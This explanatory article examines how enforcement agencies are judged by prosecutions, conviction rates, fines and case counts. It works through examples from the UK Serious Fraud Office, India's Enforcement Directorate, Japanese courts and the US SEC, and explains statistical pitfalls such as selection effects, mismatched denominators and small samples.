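# Measuring the performance of enforcement agencies: prosecutions, conviction rates and what they leave out

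## What enforcement agencies produce and what can be observed

Enforcement agencies are public bodies that look for breaches of the law and act on those they find. They include food and workplace inspectorates, fraud prosecutors, and anti-corruption agencies, which investigate, prosecute or try to prevent bribery and similar abuses of office. Governments set them up to reduce wrongdoing, but most people who pay bribes or falsify accounts hide it, so nobody has a full count of these offences. Ministers, auditors and journalists instead judge the agencies by the visible part of their work, such as inspections, charges, convictions, fines and recovered money. How well those figures indicate a fall in wrongdoing depends on how an agency's work connects to its results.

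### From budget to outcome

Researchers often describe the connection between an agency's resources and its results as a chain. *Investigating Police Productivity* (2024), a review of more than 250 works from Britain and abroad, traces how police forces turn budgets and other inputs into activities, which lead to outcomes for society.

A single fraud case shows each link in the chain from budget to outcome. The budget is the money a legislature approves, which pays for investigators, accountants and software. Activity is the work those people do, such as searching an office or reading a director's emails. An output is something the agency does and can count, here the charge against the director and any conviction that follows. The outcome is the change the agency exists to bring about, in this case less fraud. Activity and output overlap, since a search is both a day's work and something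 to count, and the police review treats the two as one. Output and outcome differ much more.

One reason is that an agency has more control over its outputs than over outcomes. Schütte (2017), in *Bespoke monitoring and evaluation of anti-corruption agencies*, argues that an agency with adequate resources should answer for its outputs, but that outcomes are less clearly its responsibility because a change of government or a funding cut can undo good work. Even a conviction is only partly the agency's own product, because a judge or jury decides the verdict.

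The other reason is that nobody can observe some outcomes directly, so people use a countable figure, called a proxy measure, instead. The same figure can be a good proxy for one thing and a bad one for another. Schütte, for example, rejects the number of corruption cases brought to trial as a proxy for the level of corruption in a country, because a rise could come from more corruption, more confidence in the courts, or both. She accepts it as a proxy for the efforts of investigators, prosecutors and judges.

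### Why a count of cases is ambiguous

A little arithmetic makes her point exact. If each offence leads to at most one case, then

cases brought = offences committed × share detected × share charged

The share detected, or detection rate, is the fraction of all offences committed that the authorities find out about. The share charged is the fraction of detected offences that end in a charge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people commit 1,000 offences in a year, the authorities detect 10% of them and prosecutors charge 50% of those detected. This produces 50 cases. If people commit 500 offences in another year and the authorities detect 20%, with the same 50% charged, there are again 50 cases. The number of cases alone therefore cannot show that there were half as many offences in the second year.

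The agency knows more than the public does. Its files record the 100 offences it detected as well as the 50 cases, so it can work out the share charged. It also needs to know how many offences were committed in total, but its files show only that there were at least 100. The total would be 2,000 at a detection rate of 5%, 500 at 20% and 200 at 50%.

Trends in the number of cases are no more reliable a guide to offending than levels are. Because the number of cases depends on offending multiplied by the detection rate and the share charged, cases can rise by 10% in a year when offending fell by about 9%, if the detection rate rose by 21% and the share charged did not change (1.10 divided by 1.21 is 0.91). Prosecutions can therefore reach a record high whether crime has risen, fallen or stayed the same.

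The three factors also affect one another. An office with enough lawyers for 50 cases will bring roughly 50 whether informants report 100 offences or 400. The share charged is 50% in the first case and 12.5% in the second, but the case count is the same. The case count of an agency at full capacity is therefore mostly a measure of staffing. Estimating the detection rate requires information from outside the case files, such as surveys of victims or inspections of people chosen at random, and these methods differ enough to need separate treatment.

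### Deterrence and the agency with no cases

The calculation so far has treated the number of offences as given, but enforcement is supposed to reduce it. Deterrence prevents offences by making people expect to be caught and punished if they commit them. A deterred offence has no victim, file or suspect, so an agency that deterred everybody would report no cases, the same as an agency that did no enforcement.

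A second invented example shows how the count changes on the way there. The chance that an offence leads to a charge is the detection rate times the share of detected offences that are charged. In this example, every ten-point rise in that chance deters 200 of 1,000 would-be offenders, each of whom would otherwise commit one offence a year.

| Chance that an offence leads to a charge | Offences committed | Cases brought |
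|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 800 | 80 |
| 25% | 500 | 125 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

As enforcement improves, the number of cases rises, peaks and then falls to zero. An agency can therefore bring 80 cases when there are 800 offences or when there are 200. Past the peak, each improvement makes the agency look less busy, and a finance ministry that read fewer cases as worse performance would cut the agency's budget when it was performing best.

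The table is based on a straight-line response for simplicity, but real bribe-payers are unlikely to respond so neatly. The general point requires only that, at some stage, offending starts to fall by a larger proportion than the chance of a charge rises, and cases decline from then on. Whether a given agency is near that stage is an empirical question. Schütte (2023), in *Specialised anti-corruption institutions*, calls conviction rates a "crude yardstick" and thinks it is even harder to tell whether convictions deter anyone. The director of a weak agency can always claim that cases are few because offending has been deterred, but that claim needs evidence other than the lack of cases.

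### Work that managers can see and results that they cannot

Other public services also have this difficulty, to varying degrees. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the American political scientist James Q. Wilson classified agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do, which he called outputs, and whether they can observe the results, which he called outcomes. His definition of "output" is broader than the one above because it includes the daily work of staff, whether or not anyone can count it.

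Wilson classified agencies by whether managers can see their staff's work and its results. In a production agency, such as a tax office processing returns, they can see both. In a procedural agency, they can see only the work. Officers in a peacetime army, for example, can inspect every drill without learning how the troops would fight. In a craft agency, such as the same army at war, managers can see only the results. In a coping agency, they can see neither. Wilson's examples include police patrol and schools, where a head teacher seldom sits in on lessons and cannot easily separate what the school taught a child from what the family did. He expected managers in coping agencies to fall back on whatever parts of the work they could count, such as traffic tickets.

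Investigators are hard to classify. Their work is hard to observe because they spend their days away from the office or deep in documents, and a supervisor may struggle to tell a patient week from an idle one. Whether their results can be observed depends on which result is meant. Detectives belong to a craft agency if the result is whether they find the burglar in a reported case, but they are closer to coping if it is less burglary. For bribery the second reading is more natural, because both parties usually want the bribe kept quiet and the reported offences are a small and unrepresentative sample. An anti-corruption investigator's results are visible in individual cases but nearly invisible in aggregate.

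In *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, Wilson (1993) argued that there are no "real" measures of a big-city police force's overall success. Murders may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to police work. The usual proxies, such as response times, arrest rates and clearance rates (the proportion of crimes solved), measure process and may or may not have any relation to crime. He observed that private schools and hospitals have equally vague goals, but in a competitive market they at least find out whether they survive, whereas police budgets mostly follow last year's budget and the state of public finances.

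He proposed that a police force choose one neighbourhood and one problem, such as a bar with constant fights or a park where muggings happen, and measure conditions before and after it acts. The force could pay a resident to count drug dealers and rough sleepers at set hours, or survey randomly chosen residents by telephone. He added that only a minority of police chiefs were likely to want to do this. The method suits disorder, which people can see, better than fraud, although an anti-corruption agency could try something similar with a single hospital's purchasing office.

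### What happens to a figure once people use it

Two well-known "laws" predict that imperfect figures will get worse over time, which would make these problems more serious.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, proposed Goodhart's law in a 1975 paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference, in a discussion of governments that had begun to use money supply targets to steer the economy. He later called it a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, quotes him as writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Steele stresses that the regularity can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when researchers collected the data.

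Suppose a safety inspectorate notices that districts with more inspections have fewer accidents, because inspectors there go wherever they suspect trouble. Headquarters then orders every district to inspect more. Inspectors comply by making short visits to tidy sites near the office, so inspections rise everywhere and the link with accidents disappears. The link depended on how inspectors chose their sites, and the order changed how they chose. This is an example of Goodhart's law, though people now use the name in a broader sense. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) apply it to any case in which people push a metric so far that improving it further does no good or does harm, and they distinguish several ways this happens.

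Campbell's law was about public administration from the start. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who spent much of his career working on how to evaluate social programmes, set it out in the mid-1970s. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He presented these as two pessimistic laws, at least for the United States, and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

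In one anecdote, Campbell compared vote counts with the census in Chicago. Officials protected the vote count with many safeguards and the census with hardly any, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided jobs, money and power, so someone always had a reason to tamper with them, while for decades hardly any political decision had depended on the census.

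Goodhart's law and Campbell's law overlap, and writers often treat them as the same, but the difference matters in practice for an enforcement agency. Goodhart's law concerns the figure, which loses the information it used to carry, while Campbell's law also covers damage to the work itself. If a fraud office rewards convictions, the conviction count may become a worse guide to performance, and its lawyers may also start to turn down the hard cases that the public most needs them to take. Turning down those cases is a form of gaming, which means improving a measured figure without improving, or while harming, the outcome it stands for, and enforcement agencies have a long record of it.

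Whether a figure comes under this pressure depends a good deal on its purpose. People use figures for at least three purposes: to justify a budget, to manage staff and to learn what works. A finance ministry can use the number of suspects charged in a year as evidence that the money bought something, and it will want a simple annual number that it can compare with last year's. A head of operations wants figures that a team can influence within months. The number of suspects charged is a poor measure for that purpose, since a team that investigates well and rightly concludes that nobody committed a crime scores zero. Better measures would be how long each stage of an investigation takes or how well a team handles its evidence. Somebody who wants to know whether prosecuting company directors reduces fraud needs a comparison with what would have happened without the prosecutions, which a count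 of charges doesn't provide.

The purposes also require different degrees of candour. An agency has to record its failures to learn from them, but it has reasons to leave them out of a budget bid. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as experiments*, observed that reforms usually promise more improvement than is possible. He concluded that most administrators wisely prefer evaluations whose results they can control, especially when the results will be public. Vague findings and missing comparisons protect them. Schütte sees the same tension in anti-corruption agencies, which are under strong pressure to show results, and warns that this should not crowd out learning what works and why. An agency can ease the conflict by keeping some figures out of both the budget round and staff appraisal, but it then has to resist publishing them in a good year.

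### The Serious Fraud Office in 2025-26

The UK's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) investigates and prosecutes the most serious fraud, bribery and corruption in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The SFO's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) lists its aims, which include to prosecute the most complex cases, deliver justice for victims, recover the proceeds of crime, work with partners abroad and "deter criminals".

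The headline figures cover resources and the earlier stages of enforcement. The SFO had a budget of £107.45 million for the year and spent about £90 million of it. Its staff searched 24 premises, arrested 14 people and charged 10 suspects, and its intelligence division received about 1,500 referrals. The searches and the charges each came from four cases, so the presence or absence of one large case can make a year look busy or quiet.

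In the 2025 Spending Review, the process by which the Treasury allocates departments' budgets, the SFO adopted a separate set of key indicators. They cover the value of "judicial outcomes" (£2.89 million), the satisfaction of victims and witnesses who gave evidence (100%), and the length of investigations. None of them bears on deterrence. The SFO's terms can also mislead. Confiscation orders and sentences are outputs in the sense used here, whatever the SFO calls them, and two of the four "outcomes" in its five-year strategy, a skilled workforce and good technology, are inputs.

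The case-count sum fits the SFO's figures only loosely. In the year that brought those 1,500 referrals, the SFO announced five new criminal cases. Dividing one number by the other would be misleading, because a referral is an allegation, not an established offence, and a case announced in 2025 may have started from information that arrived years before. The SFO's remit requires it to choose a few matters from many, so the number of cases probably depends more on its capacity and choices than on the amount of fraud in the country.

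The average Serious Fraud Office (SFO) investigation took four years and three months (the median was three years and eight months), and the SFO is preparing for trials as late as 2028. The number of suspects charged in 2025-26, which was 10, is therefore also a poor measure of offending in that year. Convictions can be overturned long after an agency has counted them. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court found the convictions of two traders, Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo, unsafe because of how the judge had directed the jury, and the SFO believes the same reasoning could apply to five more people.

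In its accounts, the SFO says it "took action" on 333 of the 335 qualifying disclosures it handled from whistleblowers about their employers, or 99.4%. According to a footnote, taking action can mean investigating fully, passing the matter to another organisation, or carrying out an initial assessment.

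## How to calculate and read a conviction rate

The SFO's 99.4% depends on what counts as taking action, and a conviction rate depends just as heavily on which larger group of cases the convictions are divided by. For India's Enforcement Directorate, ministers have published enough counts to calculate several rates from the same 55 convictions, ranging from 0.7% to 94.8%.

The Directorate investigates money laundering, which means handling the proceeds of another crime, such as bank fraud, known as the predicate offence. Under the Prevention of Money Laundering Act (PMLA), in force since July 2005, the Directorate cannot open a case until the police or another agency has registered a predicate offence. It then records an investigation and, if it finds enough evidence, files a prosecution complaint (a charge sheet) with a special court. If the judge frames charges, a trial follows.

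In a written reply on 3 February 2026, Pankaj Chaudhary, a junior finance minister, gave the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, the totals up to the end of 2025. The figures, quoted in Hindustan Times' *94.82% conviction rate in ED’s money laundering cases, govt tells Parliament*, allow three calculations.

| 55 convictions divided by | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that courts decided on the merits | 58 | 94.8% |
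| Prosecution complaints filed | 1,960 | 2.8% |
| Investigations registered | 8,391 | 0.7% |

Chaudhary used the first row, which measures how often the Directorate wins when a judge rules on the evidence. The second row mostly measures how slowly the courts reach a ruling. In the third, every investigation without a conviction counts as a failure, including the 1,278 that the Directorate closed, although closing a file is good work when nobody laundered money. Another 5,153 investigations had led to neither a complaint nor a closure.

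### Cases, defendants or charges

Suppose four directors stand trial together on three charges each. The jury convicts one director on one charge and acquits on the rest. The conviction rate is 100% by case, 25% by defendant and 8% by charge.

The Directorate calculates its conviction rate by case. According to PTI's *ED's conviction rate in PMLA cases over 92 pc* (2025), the rate is the number of cases "in which the accused have been convicted" as a percentage of those decided on the merits. A case with ten accused and one conviction would therefore seem to count as a conviction. According to Bar and Bench's *ED initiated 6,444 cases since 2014* (2025), between April 2014 and November 2025 the Directorate filed 2,416 complaints, including supplementary ones, against 16,404 people and entities, or about seven for each complaint. Courts convicted 121 people in 53 cases, or about two for each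 case. The difference may have an ordinary explanation, since smaller cases probably finish sooner and a supplementary complaint can name the same person again. Calculating a conviction rate for defendants would require the number of people tried in the decided cases.

A conviction rate is meaningless if its numerator and denominator count different units. When Chaudhary answered another question in December 2025, PTI's *ED files 6 312 cases while conviction in 120 cases* (2025) reported 120 convictions in 6,312 cases as "0.01 per cent". The division gives 1.9%, but even that is not a valid rate, because the 120 were people, as The Wire reported, and the 6,312 were cases. Using cases for both, with the figures in Bar and Bench, gives 53 out of 6,444, or 0.8%.

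### Which endings count

The Directorate's formula counts only cases decided on the merits, which can make a large difference to the conviction rate. In *Cases under the Prevention of Money Laundering Act, 2002*, India's Ministry of Finance (2022) told the Rajya Sabha in December 2022 that special courts had completed trials in 36 cases. The courts had ruled on the money laundering charge in only 21, with convictions in 20. The other 15 had stopped because the predicate offence had been quashed, and without a predicate offence there is no laundering to try. The conviction rate was therefore 95% for cases decided on the merits and 56% for all 36 completed cases.

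Seven weeks later, a member of the house asked what the government would do about the low conviction rate. In *Conviction under PMLA*, India's Ministry of Finance (2023) replied that the rate was 95.65%, based on 22 convictions and one acquittal. The ministry mentioned the quashed cases but did not give their number.

Whether to leave these cases out depends on what the rate is meant to measure. Leaving them out makes sense if it measures how well the Directorate's lawyers prove laundering, since no judge had weighed their evidence and it was another agency's case that failed. It makes less sense if the rate measures how well the Directorate picks its cases, because it chose to prosecute before the predicate case was settled, and the people it accused still spent years as defendants. Either way, the number of cases left out should appear beside the rate.

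Withdrawn cases raise the same problem on a larger scale. Bar and Bench reports that India's Income Tax Department has had 522 convictions, 963 acquittals and 3,345 withdrawals since 2014-15. Its conviction rate is 35% if withdrawals are excluded and 11% if they are counted. Some withdrawals may be successes, because Indian law lets a taxpayer pay to end a prosecution.

### Periods and cohorts

Trials take years, so most convictions in any period come from cases that began before it. The Indian Express' *Cases registered by Enforcement Directorate under PMLA rose to a four-year high* (2026) put the Directorate's conviction rate at 0.93% by dividing 43 convictions in the five years to March 2026 by the 4,622 investigations it opened in those years. Few of those convictions can have come from those investigations. The finance ministry warned of the same problem in its tax figures, where convictions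 and acquittals may belong to cases filed in other years.

The alternative is a cohort rate, which follows the cases opened in a given period until they end. A July 2025 reply, reported in PTI's *ED filed closure reports in 49 PMLA cases over last 10 years* (2025), gives something close to this rate. The Enforcement Directorate opened 5,892 investigations between January 2015 and June 2025, and courts had issued eight conviction orders "in these cases", or 0.14%. The yearly figures in the Directorate's *Performance Report FY 2025-26* add up to 47 convictions by March 2025, so at least 39 came from the roughly 2,000 investigations opened before 2015. About 2% of those older investigations had produced a conviction. Their rate is higher largely because they have had longer to finish.

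NDTV's *'Even If Not Convicted...'* (2025) wrongly reported that the Directorate had filed all 5,892 cases in the first six months of 2025. Most of the published counts are consistent with one another once the period and group each one covers are stated.

| Source | Convicted cases | Compared with | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindustan Times | 55 | 58 decided on the merits | July 2005 to December 2025 | 94.8% |
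| Bar and Bench | 53 | 56 decided on the merits | April 2014 to November 2025 | 94.6% |
| PTI | 38 | 41 decided on the merits | January 2020 to July 2025 | 92.7% |
| The Indian Express | 43 | 4,622 opened | April 2021 to March 2026 | 0.9% |
| PTI | 8 | 5,892 opened, and convictions in those only | January 2015 to June 2025 | 0.1% |

The first two rows agree except for one month of verdicts, because the Directorate won no convictions before April 2014. Two other published figures fit less well. *ED Secures 124 Convictions in 56 PMLA Cases* (IANS, 2026) presents 56 convictions in 59 decided cases as the result of five years, but the Directorate's own report gives 56 as the total since 2005. *PMLA action picked momentum after 2014 conviction rate over 93 pc* (The Week, 2025) reports that the Directorate's head, Rahul Navin, spoke in May 2025 of 47 decided cases with three acquittals. That leaves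 44 convictions, three fewer than the Directorate's later series shows for the same date.

### Whether a pending case is a failure

At an August 2025 hearing on requests to review the 2022 judgment upholding the Enforcement Directorate's powers of arrest, Justice Ujjal Bhuyan of India's Supreme Court complained that the agency had registered about 5,000 cases in five years with a conviction rate below 10%, as PTI's *ED can't act like 'crook' must work within four corners of law* (2025) reports. On the same day, officials told PTI that the rate was 92.68%, from 38 convictions in 41 decided cases. The Directorate had registered 5,063 cases over the same period, so dividing convictions by registered cases, as Bhuyan did, gives a rate of about 0.75%, far below the 10% he mentioned.

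The Directorate argues that a case still waiting for trial has not failed. Its lawyer, S. V. Raju, told the court that "influential accused" hire teams of lawyers to file one application after another. The agency also says that a slow police case on the predicate offence holds up the laundering trial. Navin said in May 2026 that the conviction rate was 94% and that most of the 2,400 or more pending cases would end in conviction, according to Rediff's *Financial Crimes Decline Due To Agency Action* (2026).

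Dividing convictions by all complaints filed counts undecided cases as losses, so the rate falls whenever the agency files more. The yearly numbers in the Enforcement Directorate's *Annual Report 24 25* (2025) and its later performance report add up to about 2,400 complaints by March 2026, up from 1,960 three months earlier. Convictions as a share of complaints filed fell from 2.8% to 2.3%, although courts had not ruled against the Directorate more often.

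Navin's forecast is much harder to support. If every undecided complaint failed, the final rate on the 1,960 would be 2.8%, and if every one succeeded it would be nearly 100%. The 58 decided cases narrow that range only if they resemble the rest, and Raju's explanation is a reason to doubt that they do. If rich defendants can delay their trials, the pending cases include more of the well-defended ones, which are probably harder to win. There is a hint of this in the cases against politicians. In its reply *Conviction rate of Enforcement Directorate in cases against politicians*, India's Ministry of Finance (2024) reported that the Directorate registered 132 cases against current and former legislators and other political figures from January 2019 to July 2024. Courts completed five trials and convicted in one, a rate far below 94%. Five trials are too few to settle anything, though, and the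 other four may have ended because a predicate case collapsed.

The pace of verdicts also matters. The Indian Express reported that 2,444 cases were awaiting a verdict at the end of June 2026, and the Directorate has won nine convictions in each of the past two years. At about a dozen verdicts a year, the courts would need about two centuries to clear this backlog. Justice Surya Kant suggested special courts that hear these cases every day. Meanwhile, an accusation can itself be a punishment. According to Business Standard, Justice Gavai told the government's lawyer that it had succeeded in "sentencing them almost without a trial for years together". Conviction rates don't measure this harm, but an agency could separately report the median time that defendants it has not convicted have spent in custody.

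### Guilty pleas, settlements and appeals

The UK's benchmark-rate cases involve both guilty pleas and appeals. Libor and Euribor were averages of banks' daily estimates of their own borrowing costs, and they were used to set interest rates on loans around the world. In 2012 the SFO began investigating traders for rigging them. It obtained nine convictions, and juries acquitted 11 people, according to AP's *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed*. Two of the convictions were guilty pleas and seven were jury verdicts, according to the SFO's breakdown in The Independent's *Traders found guilty of rigging interest rates have convictions quashed*. The SFO's conviction rate was therefore 45% with the pleas (9 of 20) and 39% without them (7 of 18).

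The difference is small here because few of the traders pleaded guilty. When most defendants plead guilty, a rate that includes pleas will be high whatever the results of the contested trials. A guilty plea is a conviction, but it is weaker evidence than a conviction at trial that the prosecutor could have proved the case, since defendants may plead guilty to get a shorter sentence. A useful report therefore gives the rate both with and without guilty pleas.

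Settlements are harder to count in a conviction rate. Since 2014 British prosecutors have been able to make a deferred prosecution agreement, under which a company pays a penalty and promises reforms while the charge is suspended. A judge has to approve it, but there is no conviction. In 2017 the supermarket company Tesco Stores accepted one in a case about overstated profits. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) also charged three former executives, and all three were acquitted. The SFO's success rate in the case is zero out of three if only verdicts count, or one out of four if the agreement counts as a success. Neither figure makes clear that one company settled and three people were acquitted, so settlements are better reported on a separate line.

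Those benchmark-rate figures date from before the appeals. Juries convicted Tom Hayes, formerly of Citigroup and UBS, in 2015 and Carlo Palombo of Barclays in 2019. The Court of Appeal upheld both verdicts in March 2024, according to *Supreme Court quashes City traders’ fraud convictions* (2025) by the Criminal Cases Review Commission, the public body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice. The Supreme Court quashed both convictions in July 2025. On 7 October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five more former Barclays traders: Jonathan Mathew, Jay Merchant, Alex Pabon, Philippe Moryoussef and Colin Bermingham. The commission had found nothing to distinguish their cases from the first two, according to its *Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders’ convictions are quashed*.

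All seven jury convictions have now been overturned, leaving only the two guilty pleas. The SFO's conviction rate for the investigation has fallen from 45% to 10%, more than a decade after the first trial. It would be harsh to blame the SFO for the whole drop, because the errors were in the judges' directions, and the Supreme Court said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes and Palombo. The SFO decided against retrials, so no new jury will consider that evidence. Agencies can account for successful appeals by publishing the original verdicts, revising the figures for the year of each conviction, and recording why it was overturned.

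### The selection effect

Prosecutors choose which cases to bring, so their conviction rates depend on those choices as well as on their skill. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases counted are not a random sample. For example, an invented office has 100 possible cases. The chance of conviction is 95% in each of the 40 strong cases, 70% in each of the 30 medium ones and 40% in each of the 30 weak ones.

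| Cases the office tries | Trials | Expected convictions | Expected acquittals | Conviction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong only | 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% |
| Strong and medium | 70 | 59 | 11 | 84% |
| All | 100 | 71 | 29 | 71% |

The lawyers and the evidence are the same in every row. Adding a case with any chance of success raises the expected number of convictions, but it lowers the expected conviction rate if that chance is below the average for the cases already in court. An office that takes its strongest cases first can therefore always protect its expected rate by turning down the next one.

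Choosing which cases to try can easily hide differences in skill. Suppose a second office tries all 100 cases, and its better lawyers add five percentage points to the chance of conviction in each. It wins 76 convictions, a rate of 76%, and looks much worse than an office with ordinary lawyers that tries only the strong cases.

### What prosecutors may be trying to maximise

In *An Economic Analysis of the Courts* (1971), the American economist William Landes assumed that a prosecutor wants as much expected punishment as the budget will buy. If case *i* has a chance of conviction *P*, which rises with the money *R* spent on it, and would bring a sentence *S*, the prosecutor chooses the spending to

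maximise the sum of *P*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ) × *S*ᵢ, with total spending no greater than the budget.

In Landes's model, the prosecutor spends on each case until one more pound would add the same expected punishment in every case. Serious cases therefore get more money, and some weak cases are worth bringing. Suppose two cases cost the same, and one has a 40% chance of a ten-year sentence while the other has a 95% chance of a one-year sentence. The expected sentences are 4 years and 0.95 years, so the prosecutor takes the weaker case first and accepts a lower conviction rate. The model also explains plea bargains, because a plea frees money for other cases and spares the defendant the cost and risk of a trial.

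In *Convictions versus Conviction Rates* (2009), Eric Rasmusen, Manu Raghav and Mark Ramseyer model a prosecutor who cares about the number of convictions, the conviction rate and personal goals unrelated to either. In a simplified version using the invented pool above, the office gets one point for each conviction and *w* points for each percentage point of its conviction rate. If *w* is below about 0.9, the office does best by trying every case. Between 0.9 and about 1.96, it does best by dropping the weak cases, and above that by trying only the strong ones. A minister who praises a high conviction rate in effect raises *w*, which can lead the office to try fewer cases.

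The three also compared county crime statistics with a survey of American state prosecutors. In a simple comparison, offices with bigger budgets had slightly lower conviction rates, as one would expect if extra money lets an office prosecute weaker cases. After they controlled for other differences between districts, bigger budgets were associated with both more prosecutions and higher conviction rates. Extra money can pay for more cases or better preparation, so a change in the rate after a budget increase is hard to interpret without knowing how the office spent the money.

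### Japan's 99%

Japanese courts convict more than 99% of the defendants who come before them. In *Why Is the Japanese Conviction Rate So High?* (2001), Ramseyer and Rasmusen tested whether judges convict to protect their careers. They studied the careers and rulings of 321 judges and found that those who acquitted did have worse careers afterwards. But these were mostly judges who had acquitted on points of statutory or constitutional law, often in politically charged cases. Judges who acquitted because the prosecutors had the wrong person did not seem to suffer for it. Ramseyer and Rasmusen concluded that the conviction rate is more likely high because Japan's few prosecutors take only the most obviously guilty people to court.

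Part of the gap between Japan's conviction rate and those of other countries comes from which cases are counted. Japanese procedure has traditionally had no equivalent of the guilty plea, so defendants who confess still go through a trial, and their convictions count toward the rate. Japan's rate in contested trials is lower, though still very high.

The sociologist David Johnson found in *The Japanese Way of Justice* (2002) that Japanese prosecutors had light caseloads by American standards, and that their caution came more from an office culture that treats an acquittal as a serious failure than from overwork. If he is right, prosecutors are still selecting which cases to bring, but a bigger budget would not change that.

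A more serious objection is that prosecutors' selection of cases is reassuring only if the evidence is sound. Japanese police and prosecutors can hold a suspect for up to 23 days before charging, and they rely heavily on confessions. A confession makes a case look strong to a prosecutor deciding whether to bring it, even if the confession is false. Iwao Hakamada confessed under interrogation, and a court sentenced him to death for murder in 1968. His case counted as a success in the 99% conviction rate until 2024, when a court acquitted him at a retrial and found that investigators had fabricated evidence against him.

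The career data also leave room for doubt. Acquittals are so rare that there are few careers to study, and a judge who sees colleagues suffer after acquitting may not consider the legal grounds for those acquittals. Ramseyer and Rasmusen's evidence weakens the claim that judges face punishment for freeing innocent people, but it does not rule out a general reluctance to acquit.

### Care or timidity

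A high conviction rate can reflect good judgement. A trial is expensive and frightening, and an innocent defendant can lose a job, savings or years of freedom before a verdict. The code that governs prosecutors in England and Wales, which the SFO follows, allows a charge only if a conviction is more likely than not. Under that rule the invented office should never try its 30 weak cases, and its conviction rate should be about 84%. Trying those 30 suspects instead of letting them go would put 18 people through trials that end in acquittal.

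A high conviction rate can also come from avoiding difficult defendants. Jesse Eisinger's *The Chickenshit Club* (2017), about why American prosecutors charged so few executives after the financial crisis, takes its title from a speech James Comey gave as chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. Comey asked which of his lawyers had never had an acquittal or a hung jury, then used the phrase for those who raised their hands. He meant that lawyers who never lose are probably passing up cases they ought to bring. This does the most harm in bribery and corporate fraud cases, because the defendants can pay for a strong defence and the evidence seldom looks certain at the outset.

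The code's threshold gives a rough way to tell the two apart. An office that charges whenever the chance of conviction is above 50% will bring some cases with a 55% or 60% chance and lose many of them. A conviction rate of 95% or more therefore means either that there are hardly any borderline cases, which is unlikely in complex fraud, or that the office applies a stricter test than the law requires.

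A better method, which most agencies could adopt cheaply, is for the lawyer to record an estimated chance of conviction before each charge. After a few years the office compares the estimates with the verdicts. If it wins 90% of the cases that its lawyers rated at 60%, the lawyers are too pessimistic and have probably turned down cases they could have won. If it wins only 40% of them, it is charging people too readily. Outside lawyers could also review a random sample of the cases that the office declined, since the conviction rate does not cover those.

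### Small numbers

Many specialist agencies try so few cases that chance alone moves the rate a great deal. If an office wins 8 of 10 trials, its conviction rate is 80%, but the chance of conviction behind that result could be quite different. Statisticians express this with a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. The textbook formula gives 55% to 105%, which is impossible. A formula that the statistician Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927 works better for small samples. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of trials and *z* = 1.96, the interval is

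[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) for 8 convictions in 10 trials runs from about 49% to 94%. For 10 convictions in 10 trials it is 72% to 100%, so an office that normally loses a quarter of its cases could still have a perfect year. With 80 convictions in 100 trials, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. An office that holds ten trials a year, with a constant 80% chance of winning each, will win all ten in about 11% of years and six or fewer in about 12%. A newspaper could therefore report a triumph one year and a collapse the next even though the office's chance of winning had not changed.

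The same formula gives an interval of 86% to 98% for the Enforcement Directorate's 55 convictions out of 58, and 4% to 62% for its one conviction in five trials of politicians. These intervals account only for chance variation. They would apply to the pending cases only if the decided cases were a random sample of all cases filed.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent of each other, which is seldom true in related cases. Several juries returned the seven benchmark-rate convictions over four years, but all seven were overturned after a single Supreme Court judgment about how judges should have directed those juries.

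## Counting cases, fines and recovered assets

Many enforcement agencies have no conviction rate because they bring civil cases instead of criminal ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices stock markets, brokers and investment funds, can fine people and companies, make them hand over illegal profits (disgorgement) and bar them from the industry, but it cannot send anyone to prison. Every year it announces how many enforcement actions it filed and how much people and companies were ordered to pay. Members of Congress, journalists and law firms judge it largely by those two totals, which depend on counting rules as heavily as a conviction rate depends on its denominator.

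### What counts as an enforcement action

To find out how much the counting rules matter, Velikonja (2016), in *Reporting Agency Performance*, examined 9,679 enforcement actions that the SEC listed for fiscal years 2000 to 2014. The SEC counts legal proceedings, not investigations or offenders, and one offence can lead to several proceedings. In May 2013, for example, it sued Robert Gist for working as an unregistered broker and defrauding his customers of at least $5.4 million. It then opened two more cases, one to bar him from the securities industry and one to stop him from appearing before the SEC as a lawyer. The SEC therefore counted Gist as three actions and three defendants in that year's total.

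Velikonja, a law professor, calls the lawsuit a primary action and the two later cases follow-on actions. The SEC also sometimes files two cases at once against the same person, because an injunction must come from a court and a cease-and-desist order must come from the SEC's in-house judges. Over the 15 years, these repeat proceedings grew from 23% to 34% of the actions the SEC reported.

By the SEC's count, actions rose by 50%, from 503 in fiscal 2000 to a record 755 in fiscal 2014. Without the repeat proceedings, they rose by 31%, from 388 to 507, with a peak of 510 in 2009. Velikonja also removed contempt cases, which punish people for disobeying earlier orders, and cases against companies that had failed to file their regular reports. The number of remaining cases was roughly flat from 2002 to 2014.

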